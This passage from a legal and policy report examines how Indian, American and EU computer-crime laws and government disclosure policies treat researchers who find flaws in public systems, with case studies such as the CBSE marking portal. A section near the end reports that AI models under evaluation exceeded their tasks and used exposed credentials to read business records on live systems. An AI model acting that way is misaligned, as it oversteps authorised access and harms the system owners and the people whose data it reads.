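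The other half of the cyber terrorism offence does not require that intent. A person commits it by knowingly or intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and so obtaining information that is restricted for reasons of state security or foreign relations. Obtaining any other "restricted" information this way is enough if the person has reason to believe that someone may use it to injure any of a long list of interests. The list includes public order, decency and morality, and extends to defamation and the advantage of any "group of individuals".

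A persuasive report of a flaw explains what a criminal or a foreign state could do with the exposed data. Under this wording, a prosecutor could quote that explanation as proof that the tester had reason to believe the data was dangerous. It is doubtful that a judge would convict a well-meaning tester of terrorism on this basis, but the possible charge matters from the start of the case because it affects bail.

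### Federal computers in the United States

Section 1030(a)(3) of the CFAA makes trespassing in federal government computers a separate offence. The Ninth Circuit's *Unlawfully Accessing Nonpublic Computer Used by the Government* (2026), a model jury instruction, lists what prosecutors must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a nonpublic computer of a federal department or agency, and must have done so without authorisation. The computer must also have been exclusively for the government's use, or the defendant's conduct must have affected its use by or for the government. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant obtained any information or intended any harm.

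The word "nonpublic" matters most to testers. The Department of Justice gives the example of an agency whose web servers are public but whose database server probably isn't. Reading a federal web page is therefore not this offence, but getting through the page into the database behind it may be. A system may still be covered if the government rents space on it from a private company, because the government still uses it. The requirement that an intrusion affect the government's use is not much of an obstacle for prosecutors. According to the manual, almost any intrusion threatens the confidentiality and integrity of a network and forces staff to check it.

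Even so, section 1030(a)(3) adds little to a tester's risk. A first offence carries a maximum of one year in prison, the same as the basic offence of obtaining information, which also covers federal computers. Looking at data counts as obtaining it, so hardly anyone could enter a system without also committing the basic offence. The manual suggests that prosecutors may prefer the basic charge because aggravating factors can raise it to a felony. Section 1030(a)(3) would matter mainly where prosecutors can show that someone got in but not that they saw any data.

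Section 1030(a)(1) is far more serious, with up to ten years in prison for a first offence. It covers information that the government has formally protected for reasons of national defence or foreign relations, and certain nuclear data. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's document site, a person who gains unauthorised access to such information commits this offence only if they have reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. They must also wilfully pass it to someone not entitled to it, or wilfully keep it and fail to give it to an official who is. The American offence is therefore narrower than the Indian one, which is complete once a person has obtained the information. A tester who came across classified files and handed them over at once should be outside section 1030(a)(1), but one who kept a copy as proof might not be. The Department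 of Justice notes that prosecutors charge this offence "quite rarely" and tend to use an older espionage law instead.

### Critical infrastructure in the EU

The EU directive requires states to set a maximum prison sentence of at least two years for illegal access, except in minor cases. The maximum must be at least five years for people who interfere with critical infrastructure systems or their data, for instance by interrupting a service or by altering or deleting records, but this higher figure does not apply to access alone. A recital lists government networks as an example of critical infrastructure. A tester who changes one harmless entry to prove that strangers can edit a government database therefore takes a much greater legal risk than one who only reads it.

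Member states can go beyond these minimums, and France punishes even access alone more severely for some state systems. Article 323-1 of its penal code sets a maximum of three years in prison for fraudulently entering a system, and seven if the state runs the system and it processes personal data.

### The same password on two systems

Suppose a tester finds a working password in the code of a public page, logs in once, looks at a single record, and reports the problem the same day. The table compares the maximum prison terms for a first offence on an ordinary municipal website and on a system with special legal status.

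| Legal order | Ordinary municipal site | System with special status |
|---|---|---|
| India | None without dishonesty or fraud, though compensation may be due; otherwise 3 years | Protected system: 10 years; life if section 66F applies |
| United States | 1 year; 5 with an aggravating factor | Nonpublic federal computer: the same; 10 years for keeping or passing on national-security information |
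| EU | National law decides; the maximum must be at least 2 years unless the case is minor | Critical infrastructure: the same for access; at least 5 years for interference |

In India, one notification can turn the same test from a matter of compensation into a crime with a ten-year maximum sentence. Neither American law nor the EU directive increases liability so sharply for access alone. The American term "protected computer", which covers both sites, can mislead here. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, an earlier edition of the manual, explains that the term has "nothing to do with the security of the computer".

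The gap is even wider if the password doesn't work. An attempt to access a protected system carries the same ten years as a success. On an ordinary Indian site, a failed login would be a crime only if the tester acted dishonestly or fraudulently, and the maximum would be half the usual three years. The CFAA punishes attempts the same way as completed offences. The EU directive requires states to punish attempts to interfere with systems or data, but not attempts to gain access.

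### How could a tester know that a system is protected?

Section 70 requires a government to announce in the official gazette that a system is protected. It does not require notice anywhere else, such as a warning on the agency's login page. A tester would have to search both the central gazette and the gazette of the state concerned, because state governments can notify systems that fall within their own powers, which include local government.

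A tester who finds the notification may still not know which computers it covers. In 2022 the central government issued a notification covering the core banking system of ICICI Bank, a large private bank, and "the computers of its associated dependencies". An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether a particular web server is included. The tester could ask the agency, but an agency that has never invited testing may find the question suspicious.

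Ignorance of the notification might not be a defence either. In *State of Maharashtra v. Mayer Hans George* (1965), the Supreme Court restored the conviction of an airline passenger for carrying gold through Bombay on his way from Switzerland to the Philippines. The rule that made this a crime had appeared in the Indian gazette only days before his flight, and he said he had not known of it. The majority held that publication in India was enough. A tester could argue that their case is different because a computer's protected status is a fact about that computer, and the BNS excuses some honest mistakes of fact but not mistakes of law. A prosecutor would answer that the notification is part of the law.

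Governments have some reason not to advertise these systems, because a convenient list would show attackers which computers matter most. That reason is weaker if a system is already named in the gazette, and a notice on its login page would warn testers before their first attempt.

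## How governments have treated researchers who reported flaws

Officials have thanked some people who reported flaws in public systems, ignored others, and had a few arrested. The response has often had little to do with how far the person intruded into the system. In 2026 a student in India logged in to examiners' accounts on a national exam system without permission, and a cybersecurity centre at a public institute hired him. The Missouri reporter who had only read the code of a public web page spent four months under threat of prosecution.

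### The exam-marking portal

The Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE) runs school-leaving exams for much of India and has more than 28,000 affiliated schools. On 9 February 2026 it announced that examiners would mark that year's Class 12 (final-year) papers on screen. Staff scanned the handwritten answers, and examiners around the country logged in to mark them on a website that ran on OnMark, a product of the Hyderabad contractor Coempt EduTeck. Several thousand examiners used the website, and the results of 1.78 million students depended on it, according to SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group.

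Nisarga Adhikary, who was 19 and waiting for his own Class 12 results, began looking at the site's public login page in February. He told the news agency IANS (*Found CBSE portal vulnerabilities in 20 minutes, not afraid of FIR*, 2026) that the page sent every visitor about 9,000 lines of code, which he went through with AI tools. He said the code contained a master password that opened the account of any examiner whose user ID he could supply. He found some IDs through web searches, logged in, and saw that he could open answer papers and give marks.

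Adhikary says he made the discovery on 25 February. He reported it to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, and sent screen recordings when it asked for more evidence. CERT-In then replied that it had registered the matter and that the authority concerned was taking action. According to his account in NDTV (2026), he heard little more. After he followed up repeatedly with CBSE, the board took the portal offline for three or four days and made some changes, but left other flaws in place. He also told IANS that he had reported 45 further vulnerabilities to CBSE and received no response.

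Some of this can be checked against a public copy of the site's code saved on 3 March. Adhikary said that most of the flaws he had reported were still in it, according to *'Son Im Crine'* (Shivani, 2026). The copy dates from six days after his report, so it shows that the repair was not immediate but is weak evidence of a three-month delay.

Adhikary's published account spread widely on 25 May, 89 days after his report. Many security researchers give a system's owner about 90 days before they publish. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, notes that researchers usually publish after a repair, but sometimes do so earlier if a deadline for the repair has passed. Adhikary also said he had waited until the board declared the results. By then an intruder would have had less opportunity to interfere with the marking, although students could still apply for re-marking.

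### The board's two answers

CBSE denied the claims within two days. Deccan Chronicle's *Student Claims Marking Portal Hack, CBSE Denies* dates the denial to a Tuesday, while Shivani dates it to the Wednesday. The board said that Adhikary had entered a testing site that held only sample data. It said examiners had done the real marking on a site at a different address, which had not been breached and did not contain the flaws he described.

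Adhikary replied that the account he had accessed belonged to a real teacher at a real school, whom the board had assigned to mark papers that year. SFLC.in also says the board deployed the system at the address he tested, though it may have relied on him for this. If he is right about the teacher, the site held at least one real person's details, which is hard to reconcile with the description "sample data". That would not prove that the site also held real answer papers or marks.

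The first version of the board's denial also gave the wrong web address, one that nobody owned. Somebody bought it for 99 rupees and redirected it to Adhikary's blog, which contained the accusation the board was denying. The board then corrected the statement.

After publishing, Adhikary kept looking and said he found scanned answer sheets and question papers open to the public in the system's cloud storage. He estimated that nearly 30 million answer sheets were accessible. On 31 May the board changed its tone. The Pioneer's *CBSE breaks silence on OSM row* reported the board's statement that it had been closely monitoring vulnerabilities in "the OnMark portal of our service provider", and that experts from government agencies and the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) had been strengthening the system for several days. According to NDTV's *Nisarga Adhikary*, the board also said that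 the flaws it and its experts had identified were now contained.

This was an admission that the contractor's system had flaws, but the board did not withdraw its account of February. South First (2026) reported that the board still maintained in early June that the site in the news reports was a testing environment. The outlet also reported that no public evidence had emerged of anyone altering marks. By then the two sides agreed that OnMark was insecure but still disagreed about whether Adhikary had reached the system that examiners used.

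By that time the board itself was under investigation. A parliamentary committee asked it to explain the reported lapses, and the education minister conceded that people had raised "certain issues" about the portal. The government transferred the board's chairman and secretary. After a student alleged that the board had loosened the tender's conditions in ways that helped Coempt, the cabinet secretariat appointed a one-member committee to examine how the board had bought the marking system. The allegation remained unproven. SFLC.in asked CERT-In and two ministries for a forensic audit and for notice to everyone whose data the flaws had exposed.

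### The police case over a different portal

On 5 June, eleven days after Adhikary's post spread, Delhi Police registered an FIR, the document that opens a criminal investigation, on a complaint from CBSE. The evidence suggests this was not retaliation, though the timing made it look that way and an interviewer asked Adhikary whether he was worried.

The complaint concerned the Post-Result Services Portal, where students apply to have their marks checked. CBSE's statement (2026) described three days of heavy malicious traffic from many addresses inside and outside India. The attackers apparently wanted to destabilise the portal, shut out legitimate users and extract information. CBSE named no suspect in the statement. A senior police official said the FIR cites sections 66 and 43(f) of the IT Act, according to UNI's *CBSE Portal targeted in coordinated cyber attacks; FIR registered, probe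 underway* (2026), which described the suspects as "unknown cyber attackers". PTI's *Delhi Police files FIR after CBSE complaints of 'coordinated' cyberattacks* (2026) lists the same sections.

Section 43(f) forbids denying authorised people access to a computer, which fits a flood of traffic. Logging in to an examiner's account would come under section 43(a) instead. Adhikary said the FIR was about something different, and that neither he nor those who had researched the marking system with him had taken part in the attack. On this evidence, the FIR did not name him or any other researcher.

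Researchers could not ignore the police case altogether, because the police can add suspects and offences as an investigation proceeds, and the board had also alleged attempts to extract data. The board's account also warrants some caution. It said the portal had stayed fully functional through the first day of the attacks (IANS, 2026, *Delhi Police files FIR over cyberattacks on CBSE portal*), but students said they had met repeated failures since applications opened on 19 May and were still struggling to submit forms (Mufti, 2026, *CBSE files police complaint citing cyber attacks, police launch probe*).

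A week earlier, unnamed government sources had blamed "50-odd children" for strange fees on the portal, which ranged from one rupee to about 68,000. In The Hitavada's *CBSE portal hit by malicious attack* (2026), a source accuses the students of manipulating the system, "out of fun" or with bad intent, but the report also calls the problem a glitch in the link to a bank's payment service. An agency whose website keeps failing has an obvious reason to prefer blaming students. The June traffic may well have been a real attack, but in May a student who had only seen a wrong fee on the screen could have become a suspect.

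### A job, a request and an email

Later in June, IIT Kanpur's cybersecurity centre, C3iHub, hired Adhikary as a threat-intelligence engineer. National Herald's *IIT-Kanpur recruits teen who flagged flaws in CBSE's digital evaluation system* reports that the job was on contract rather than permanent. On his page at the institute, Adhikary writes that its director contacted him after reading his account of the CBSE flaws. IIT Kanpur was also among the bodies whose experts had helped the board defend its post-result portal.

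The job was a strong sign of official approval, but it gave him little legal protection. A public institute cannot permit its staff to enter another agency's computers, and the police can still investigate what employees did before they were hired.

Adhikary kept testing and, by his own count, sent CERT-In more than 60 reports about government portals and private companies between May and August. At the end of August, CERT-In asked him to hold off publicising vulnerabilities while owners were fixing them. He refused and accused the agency of incompetence, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In asks teen researcher to hold off public vulnerability disclosures* (2026).

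CERT-In's request was normal for coordinated disclosure, because criminals can use a published flaw until the owner repairs it, and the people they harm had no say in the flaw or its publication. Adhikary still had some reason to distrust the process. In the spring he had waited three months and, by his account, received little response, but the board acted within a week once the flaws were in the news. That experience justifies setting a deadline more than it justifies a general refusal to wait, because some owners of the systems in those 60 reports may have been working on repairs.

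He was probably free to refuse CERT-In's request. Section 70B of the IT Act allows CERT-In to give directions to any person and makes disobeying them an offence, but this does not apply to requests. If CERT-In had issued a formal direction, the same reply could have exposed him to prosecution.

By 1 September he had gone further and emailed CERT-In and other government recipients from an official government account. Hindustan Times' *Told to stop posting flaws, teen hacker uses govt email ID* (2026) describes the email as demonstrating another potential security lapse, while its headline calls it trolling. Later that month NDTV reported that the US Department of Justice had named him in its hall of fame.

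### Which acts carried the most risk

No court has ruled on anything Adhikary did. Reading the page's code carried the least risk, and running it through an AI tool did not add to that risk, since the code was already on his own machine. Reporting the flaw was lawful too, though the screen recordings he sent to CERT-In would prove to a court that he had accessed the system.

Logging in to the examiners' accounts was much riskier. He could owe compensation even if a court accepted that he was honest. If it did not, he could be charged under section 66 and also under section 66C, which punishes dishonest or fraudulent use of another person's password with up to three years in prison. He took nothing and reported the flaw at once, which is good evidence of honesty. The board's defence that this was a testing site with sample data would also help him, because it is hard to injure anyone by looking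 at such data. The access would still be unlawful, because a testing site also has an owner. That owner may be Coempt, the contractor, which could then complain even if the board preferred not to pursue the matter.

The legality of his access to the cloud storage is less clear. If the files were open to everyone, as he alleged, he bypassed no barrier to reach them, which would help him more in an American court and in many EU states than in India. By then he also knew that the board rejected his findings, so he could hardly claim that it would have welcomed another look. Opening a few sheets to confirm the problem is also easier to defend than downloading them in bulk.

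The September email probably carried the most legal risk. In February he could say that he had to try the password to learn whether it worked, but that argument is weaker for an email sent during a quarrel with its recipients. Much would depend on how he gained control of the account and whether the email made clear who wrote it. An email that appeared to come from an official could support a charge of cheating by impersonation under section 66D, though one that openly mocked its readers would have deceived nobody. If a government had notified the mail system as a protected system, the much stricter section 70 would apply.

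His lenient treatment set no legal precedent. The next student who logs in with a password from a public page can point out that the authorities tolerated it once, but has no court judgment to cite.

### Two earlier Indian cases

Hari Prasad, an engineer in Hyderabad, fared much worse after testing a voting machine. In 2010 he and colleagues, including the American computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, showed that someone with brief access to an Indian electronic voting machine could change its results. They had studied a real machine from a source they would not name.

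That August, police arrested Prasad at his home and took him to Mumbai, where a machine had gone missing from a government store. They accused him of theft and breaking in under the Indian Penal Code. Computer-crime law played no significant part, because he had the device in his possession and did not need access to a network. The police also wanted to know who had given him the machine.

Prasad spent about a week in custody before a magistrate granted him bail. The magistrate remarked that even if somebody had stolen the machine, Prasad did not appear to have acted dishonestly, since he was trying to show how tampering could happen. Theft in Indian law requires a dishonest intention, so the remark addressed a central question in the case, but it was made at a bail hearing and did not amount to an acquittal. In 2013, in a separate case, the Supreme Court told the Election Commission to introduce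 a paper record of each vote.

In 2026 the Commission faced another dispute, this time over slow repairs. In July a researcher told the Commission and CERT-In about flaws in the Commission's voter-services website and in ECINET, an app that combines tools for candidates, election observers and citizens who want to report breaches of campaign rules. Hindustan Times' *ECINET flaws were flagged to poll body, cyber-security agency CERT-In in July* (2026) reports that, as of October, CERT-In had recently confirmed one repair but many critical flaws remained.

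The second Indian case began in January 2018, when Rachna Khaira, a reporter at the *Tribune* newspaper, paid 500 rupees to a seller she had reached on WhatsApp. The seller gave her a login that let her enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph and phone number. She had shown that people with access to the system were selling it, but had not found a technical flaw.

The Unique Identification Authority of India replied that nobody had breached its store of fingerprints and iris scans, and that someone had misused a search tool meant for handling complaints. It also went to the police, whose first information report named Khaira and the newspaper along with the sellers. The report cited cheating by impersonation and forgery under the penal code, section 66 of the IT Act, and offences under the Aadhaar Act.

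Journalists' groups protested. The minister responsible for information technology replied that the case was against unknown persons, and the Authority said it would ask the police to seek the newspaper's help in finding the real culprits. The accusation softened within days under public pressure, and Khaira was never convicted. No reported judgment decided whether a journalist acts dishonestly by buying a login to expose the trade in logins. A prosecutor would argue that the journalist knew the seller had no right to sell it. The journalist would argue that she gained only a story and that her reporting made the people in the database safer.

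### Missouri and Budapest

Missouri's government quickly changed its position on Josh Renaud's conduct. Education officials first drafted a statement thanking his newspaper, according to emails the newspaper later obtained, but the administration then issued one calling him a hacker. The governor's political committee also released a video attacking the newspaper.

The governor's office cited the state offence of tampering with computer data, whose wording explains why the prosecutor saw an argument against Renaud. A person commits the offence by knowingly accessing a computer without authorisation and intentionally examining information about another person. The person need not bypass a barrier or intend harm, so Renaud would have had to argue that the public had permission to read the page.

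In 2017, an 18-year-old found a flaw in the online ticket shop that BKK, Budapest's transport authority, had just launched. The shop, built by T-Systems Hungary, accepted a price he had altered in his browser. He bought a monthly pass worth about 9,500 forints for 50 forints, told BKK almost immediately, and never used the pass.

T-Systems filed a criminal complaint. About a week later, police took the researcher from his home early in the morning and questioned him as part of an investigation into the breach of an information system, an offence under the Hungarian criminal code. His act was more intrusive than Renaud's because he had changed data and completed a purchase. It could also have looked like fraud if he had kept quiet or travelled on the pass. His prompt report was his best evidence that he had not sought any gain.

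Tens of thousands of people gave BKK the lowest possible rating on Facebook, and some protested in the street. The authorities later dropped the investigation. As in Missouri, the tester avoided a trial, but no court ruled that he had been entitled to do what he did.

### Who decides what happens to a tester

Police rarely learn of a harmless test unless somebody complains, so the system's owner usually decides first whether to involve them. The owner may be the agency itself, as with Aadhaar, or a contractor, as in Budapest. Contractors have their own reasons to complain, because a flaw in a product that several public bodies use threatens all of those contracts, and accusing a hacker suggests that an outsider caused the problem.

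Agencies have responded very differently to similar reports. In 2026 a 16-year-old in India reported that the cloud storage behind the results of an engineering entrance exam was exposed. National Herald's *Delhi Police FIR over 'attacks' on CBSE portal as re-evaluation deadline looms* reports that IIT Roorkee acknowledged the problem, said it was correcting it, and added that nobody could have altered the data. Gulf News' *The teenage ethical hacker who found serious security flaws* reports that the teenager had downloaded a small number of files as proof and then deleted them. Another agency might have called this copying theft.

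Gadgets 360's *Indian government thanks 17 year old hacker for pointing out web flaws* describes an older case, in which an official at India's foreign ministry thanked a teenager who had broken into the websites of Indian diplomatic missions in eight countries. "We are fixing codes one by one," the official wrote. On any reading of the IT Act, breaking into those websites was a more serious intrusion than reading a page's code.

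After an agency complains, the police decide how much the tester suffers in the first weeks. Police came to the homes of both Prasad and the Budapest teenager before any judge had considered their intentions. Prosecutors and magistrates were more sceptical of the complaints, but they became involved later. An embarrassed agency can therefore inflict much of the punishment by complaining, even if its case would fail at trial.

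Public opinion helped the testers in Budapest, and probably in the CBSE affair. Adhikary published when students across India were already angry about their marks, and acting against him would have looked like an attempt to silence them. But publicity did not protect Prasad, who was well known by the time of his arrest, and the Aadhaar authority complained about Khaira because of what she had published. Public support also depends on the flaw. Millions of families care about exam results, but a tester who finds a fault in a prison database or a tax office's fraud-detection model is unlikely to get much public support.

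A tester's conduct does make a difference. Prasad had a machine that the state said was stolen, and Khaira had paid for a login, so the police had more to investigate than a report about a website. But Renaud had told the agency privately and held his story until the data was offline, and the governor still accused him of a crime. Careful disclosure improves a tester's position if the case reaches a prosecutor or a judge, but these cases give much less reason to think that it prevents a complaint.

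### What well-known cases cannot show

These cases don't show how often testers get into trouble. Journalists cover an arrest, or a teenager who embarrasses a ministry, but have no reason to cover an email that leads to a quiet repair. Adhikary says he sent more than 60 reports in four months, and only a few made the news. If thousands of people report flaws to governments each year, a handful of arrests over 16 years might mean the risk of arrest is small.

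News coverage also leaves out cases in which the law deterred a researcher without an arrest. A lawyer's letter can persuade a student to delete a draft, and neither side then has a reason to talk about it. Other researchers never report the flaws they find, so there is no record of their cases. Patriot's *Hacking into threats* describes a man who found a way into the staff database of BSNL, India's state-owned telephone company. His friends advised him not to tell CERT-In, but he reported it anyway.

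Some researchers take precautions that make the risk look smaller than it is. In 2021 the hacking group Sakura Samurai found flaws in Indian government systems and asked the US Defense Department's disclosure programme to help it contact the Indian authorities. According to Gadgets 360, one member said the group had good intentions but wanted the US government to have "eyes on the situation". India's cybersecurity coordinator later said the responsible agencies had taken remedial action. The case ended well, but few students could have got a foreign government to help them make contact.

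Agencies could supply better numbers. CERT-In could publish how many reports it receives from outsiders each year, how long repairs take, and how many of those reports lead to a police complaint. Researchers would still need to survey people who found a flaw and kept quiet, because official records cannot show how many flaws go unreported.

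## Permission given in advance by government reporting policies

A government can remove much of a tester's legal risk in advance by publishing a disclosure policy that permits testing. The United States has required its federal civilian agencies to do this since 2020. India's two national reporting programmes invite people to report vulnerabilities, but neither seems to permit the tests that uncover them.

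### How a policy makes access lawful

The American, Indian and European access rules all apply only to access without permission. If the owner has already permitted the access, a prosecutor cannot prove the offence, even with a complete record of what the tester did. Thanks sent afterwards give weaker protection, because they suggest that the agency will not complain but do not change the fact that the tester went in without permission.

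To give permission in advance, a policy needs to state which systems it covers, which methods it allows, and that the agency authorises research within those limits and will not take legal action over it. CISA's template contains model wording for all of these. In the template's scope section, an agency lists its websites individually or as a whole domain, and any service not listed is "not authorized for testing".

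Under these policies, testers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to confirm that it exists. They may not take data out, use the flaw to reach other systems, overload a service, trick staff or try to enter offices. Someone who found a password in the code of a listed site could therefore probably log in once to check that it works, but would have to stop at the first personal record and could not save a copy as proof.

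The grant of authorisation and the promise not to take legal action protect testers in different ways. A promise alone would leave the access unlawful, and a contractor could sue or a prosecutor could bring a charge without the agency's help. If the agency authorised the access but made no such promise, it could still call the police whenever it thought a tester had broken the terms.

The template offers both in one sentence to anyone who makes "a good faith effort to comply". A tester who misreads the list and tests an excluded site can argue that this sentence still protects them, although the scope section supports the opposite conclusion. Someone who knew the site was excluded could not make that argument.

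### The American directive

The Defense Department was the first to try giving permission in advance. In the spring of 2016, its Hack the Pentagon programme invited outsiders to attack a few of its public websites and paid for the flaws they found. About 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 vulnerabilities that the department accepted as valid. The permission covered only registered participants and lasted less than a month. Later that year, the department published a standing policy that anyone could use.

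Civilian agencies were slower. When CISA published a draft order in November 2019, federal agencies handled outside reports inconsistently, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. CISA issued the final version, Binding Operational Directive 20-01, on 2 September 2020. On the same day, the White House budget office released a memorandum on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2020).

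The directive gave agencies 180 days to publish a policy, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to *CISA Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, a summary by the bug bounty company HackerOne, each policy must include the systems in scope, the permitted types of testing, a way to send reports and a commitment not to recommend or pursue legal action. Agencies must also accept anonymous reports. An agency's first policy could cover a single system, but CISA told agencies to add each new internet-accessible system as it launched and to cover all internet-accessible systems within two years of the directive.

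The directive still appears to be in force. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes it as a current requirement. CISA published this guidance for software makers and online services in July 2026 with the National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, and there is no sign that it has withdrawn the directive since. A separate directive from June 2026 covers how agencies prioritise security updates. The model wording is also in use. The federal service that registers .gov web addresses promises in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* to consider good-faith research authorised and not to pursue legal action over it.

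TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* cites CISA's count of more than 861 vulnerabilities that agencies fixed with the help of researchers who used its reporting platform. The count is weak evidence of legal safety, because it does not show how many of those researchers would have stayed silent without a policy.

The July guidance recommends that private suppliers give the same authorisation and make the same promise. It also advises them not to exclude researchers because of age or nationality, which would help a foreign student. But it is only advice, and the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) points out that it leaves the CFAA and every other hacking statute unchanged.

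### States and cities

Directive 20-01 binds only civilian agencies in the federal executive branch, so it did not cover the Missouri education department, whose website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers, or the city of Columbus. A researcher who follows a link from a federal benefits page to the state office that handles applications may leave the systems covered by the federal agency's policy without noticing.

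States and cities can publish their own policies, and CISA has encouraged some of them to do so. Its nonbinding *Guide to Vulnerability Reporting* for election administrators explains how to decide which systems outsiders may test, draft a readable policy, and choose one person to thank researchers and another to vet and fix the flaws.

A state policy could have helped Josh Renaud. If the department had already published the model wording for that website, he would have had authorisation, and the prosecutor would have had very little basis for a case against him. The policy would not have prevented the governor from calling him a hacker at a press conference.

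### India's reporting programmes

CERT-In released its Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure and Coordination Policy on 3 September 2021. Clause 7 requires people who report flaws to "comply with all the extant laws", according to Deccan Herald's *Policy on reporting cyber vulnerabilities is flawed*. Those laws include sections 43 and 66 of the IT Act.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in New Delhi, objected that researchers may enter a network without authorisation to study a flaw, and that clause 7 restates the law that can be used against them for doing so. It asked CERT-In to exempt people who report genuine flaws and to define unauthorised access. Rohin Garg, its policy counsel, told the newspaper that fear of legal action already kept many flaws unreported, though he was relying on anecdotes. CERT-In had not replied by then.

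It is not unusual for a disclosure policy to require reporters to obey the law. *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT/CC coordination centre, includes this duty, followed by a section headed "Scope of Authorized Testing" that says what reporters may test. An owner who uses both clauses makes that testing lawful, so the duty to obey the law no longer prevents it. Clause 7 causes trouble because no such permission seems to accompany it.

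Rewriting clause 7 would solve only part of the problem. CERT-In could authorise tests of its own systems, but it does not own or run a school board's website or a tax office's database, so it cannot give the permission that section 43 requires for testing those. The exemption that the Foundation wanted would require amending the Act, because a definition of unauthorised access written by CERT-In would not bind a court. The American approach, in which a central body orders each agency to give its own permission, is more realistic. CERT-In's power to issue directions under section 70B might cover such an order, but nobody seems to have tested this.

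The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) runs the second programme, which covers critical infrastructure. NCIIPC is part of the National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency. It invites developers, researchers, security professionals "and Others" to email a completed form with supporting documents, screenshots and web addresses. It offers acknowledgement, or anonymity to those who prefer it. It does not list systems that outsiders may test, describe acceptable methods, authorise access or promise not to take legal action against researchers.

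That omission is more serious here than at CERT-In because some critical systems are also protected systems, which carry heavier penalties and require a written government order for access. An invitation to send screenshots is not such an order, and a screenshot may even prove the offence.

People still report flaws, and NCIIPC (2024) gave a figure of 1,913 vulnerabilities for the programme in its newsletter on the second quarter of 2024. The figure does not show how many people sent reports or whether any of them needed to enter a system. Contacting NCIIPC has sometimes been difficult. In 2021, the US Defense Department's disclosure programme tried to pass on findings from the Sakura Samurai group and tagged NCIIPC in a public tweet asking it to check its email, Gadgets 360 reported.

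### Did India's position change after mid-2026?

The dispute over the school board's marking portal put CERT-In under pressure in the summer of 2026, but there is no sign that CERT-In changed clause 7 or that NCIIPC began to permit testing. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the 2021 policy as the one CERT-In follows. In October 2026, CERT-In's website still directed people reporting flaws to that policy's page.

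The *OEM and technology providers guidelines* (2026), dated 10 June and available on the Delhi government's website, give vendors indicative times for developing patches, including for flaws that outsiders report through responsible disclosure. A researcher could cite those times when a vendor stalls, but they do not make the researcher's original access lawful.

An October 2026 warning in CERT-In's *Advisories* gives a better idea of how the agency understands permission. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that their models, while under evaluation, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. The models had used credentials exposed in places such as public code repositories to read business records, some containing personal data, and CERT-In called this unauthorised access.

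The advisory does not interpret the IT Act, and it concerns software that had exceeded its instructions. Still, CERT-In did not treat an exposed credential as permission to log in, and a human tester who uses one should expect the same view. The incidents also suggest a risk for researchers who test with AI agents. A disclosure policy permits tests only on the systems it covers, so an agent that uses a credential to enter a system outside that scope is acting without the policy's permission, whatever its user intended.

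### An American credit for an Indian researcher

Directive 20-01 applies to civilian agencies including the US Department of Justice, which named Nisarga Adhikary in its hall of fame, according to NDTV. Anyone who tests the department's listed systems in the permitted ways is authorised before they start, and any credit they receive afterwards is a courtesy.

The permission should also count in India, since section 43 depends on whether the owner agreed and does not require the owner to be Indian. So a tester in India can have firmer permission to examine a foreign justice ministry's website than the website of the board that marks Indian school exams. The credit itself does not prove that the tester had permission, because an agency can thank someone who went outside its policy. NCIIPC also offers to acknowledge people who report vulnerabilities.

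### Who can permit tests of a shared system?

An agency's public website may run on a contractor's software in a cloud company's data centre. Each of the three controls something that a test might touch. The agency can authorise testing of its own accounts and pages, but not testing that affects the contractor's other customers or the machines that the cloud company's customers share.

The statutes only partly settle who can give permission. Under Section 43, it can come from the owner "or any other person who is in charge", so an agency that runs a rented server could probably permit access to it. Under the EU directive, someone may hold rights over only part of a system, which suggests that each holder can authorise access to their own part. The CFAA does not specify who can authorise access, so an American court would have to work out from the contracts and technical set-up who controlled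 the area the tester entered.

CISA's instructions on hosted systems conflict. Agencies had to bring every internet-accessible system into scope within two years, yet they must leave out a hosted system if the vendor refuses to allow testing. The better reading is that the vendor's refusal takes priority, since an agency cannot give permission it does not have. However, this leaves some hosted systems out of scope, and these are the systems where outsiders are least able to tell that permission is missing. An agency could avoid this by making consent to testing a condition of the contract. Contracts already extend other federal security rules to suppliers. For example, the June 2026 directive on updates applies to contractors only if their contracts require it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on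 Risk* (2026).

In 2019, public bodies in Iowa disagreed about who could consent to a security test of a courthouse. The state's judicial branch had hired the security company Coalfire to test its defences, including those of several courthouses. On the night of 11 September, two Coalfire testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and state officials confirmed by telephone that the men were working for them.

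The sheriff arrested DeMercurio and Wynn anyway because the courthouse belonged to the county and, in his view, the state had no right to let anyone break into it. State officials then weakened the men's position by saying they had not expected forced entry, although the contract documents provided for physical testing. The men spent most of a day in jail on burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and dropped in January 2020. They sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

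The dropped charges and the settlement left open whether the state could authorise entry to a county building. The case also concerned physical entry rather than computer access, and CISA's template excludes physical testing. But the two men were jailed even though they had a contract, a signed letter and a client who answered the phone at night. An outside researcher who relies on a policy published online has less to show a police officer. If a county's website runs on a state network, the researcher would be wise to get written agreement from both the county and the state before doing anything beyond reading public pages.

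### Do these policies cover AI models?

Government reporting policies mostly cover conventional vulnerabilities. The July 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, and it does not mention AI models. That definition probably covers a government chatbot that users can prompt to reveal another citizen's file, but not one that gives wrong advice about benefits.

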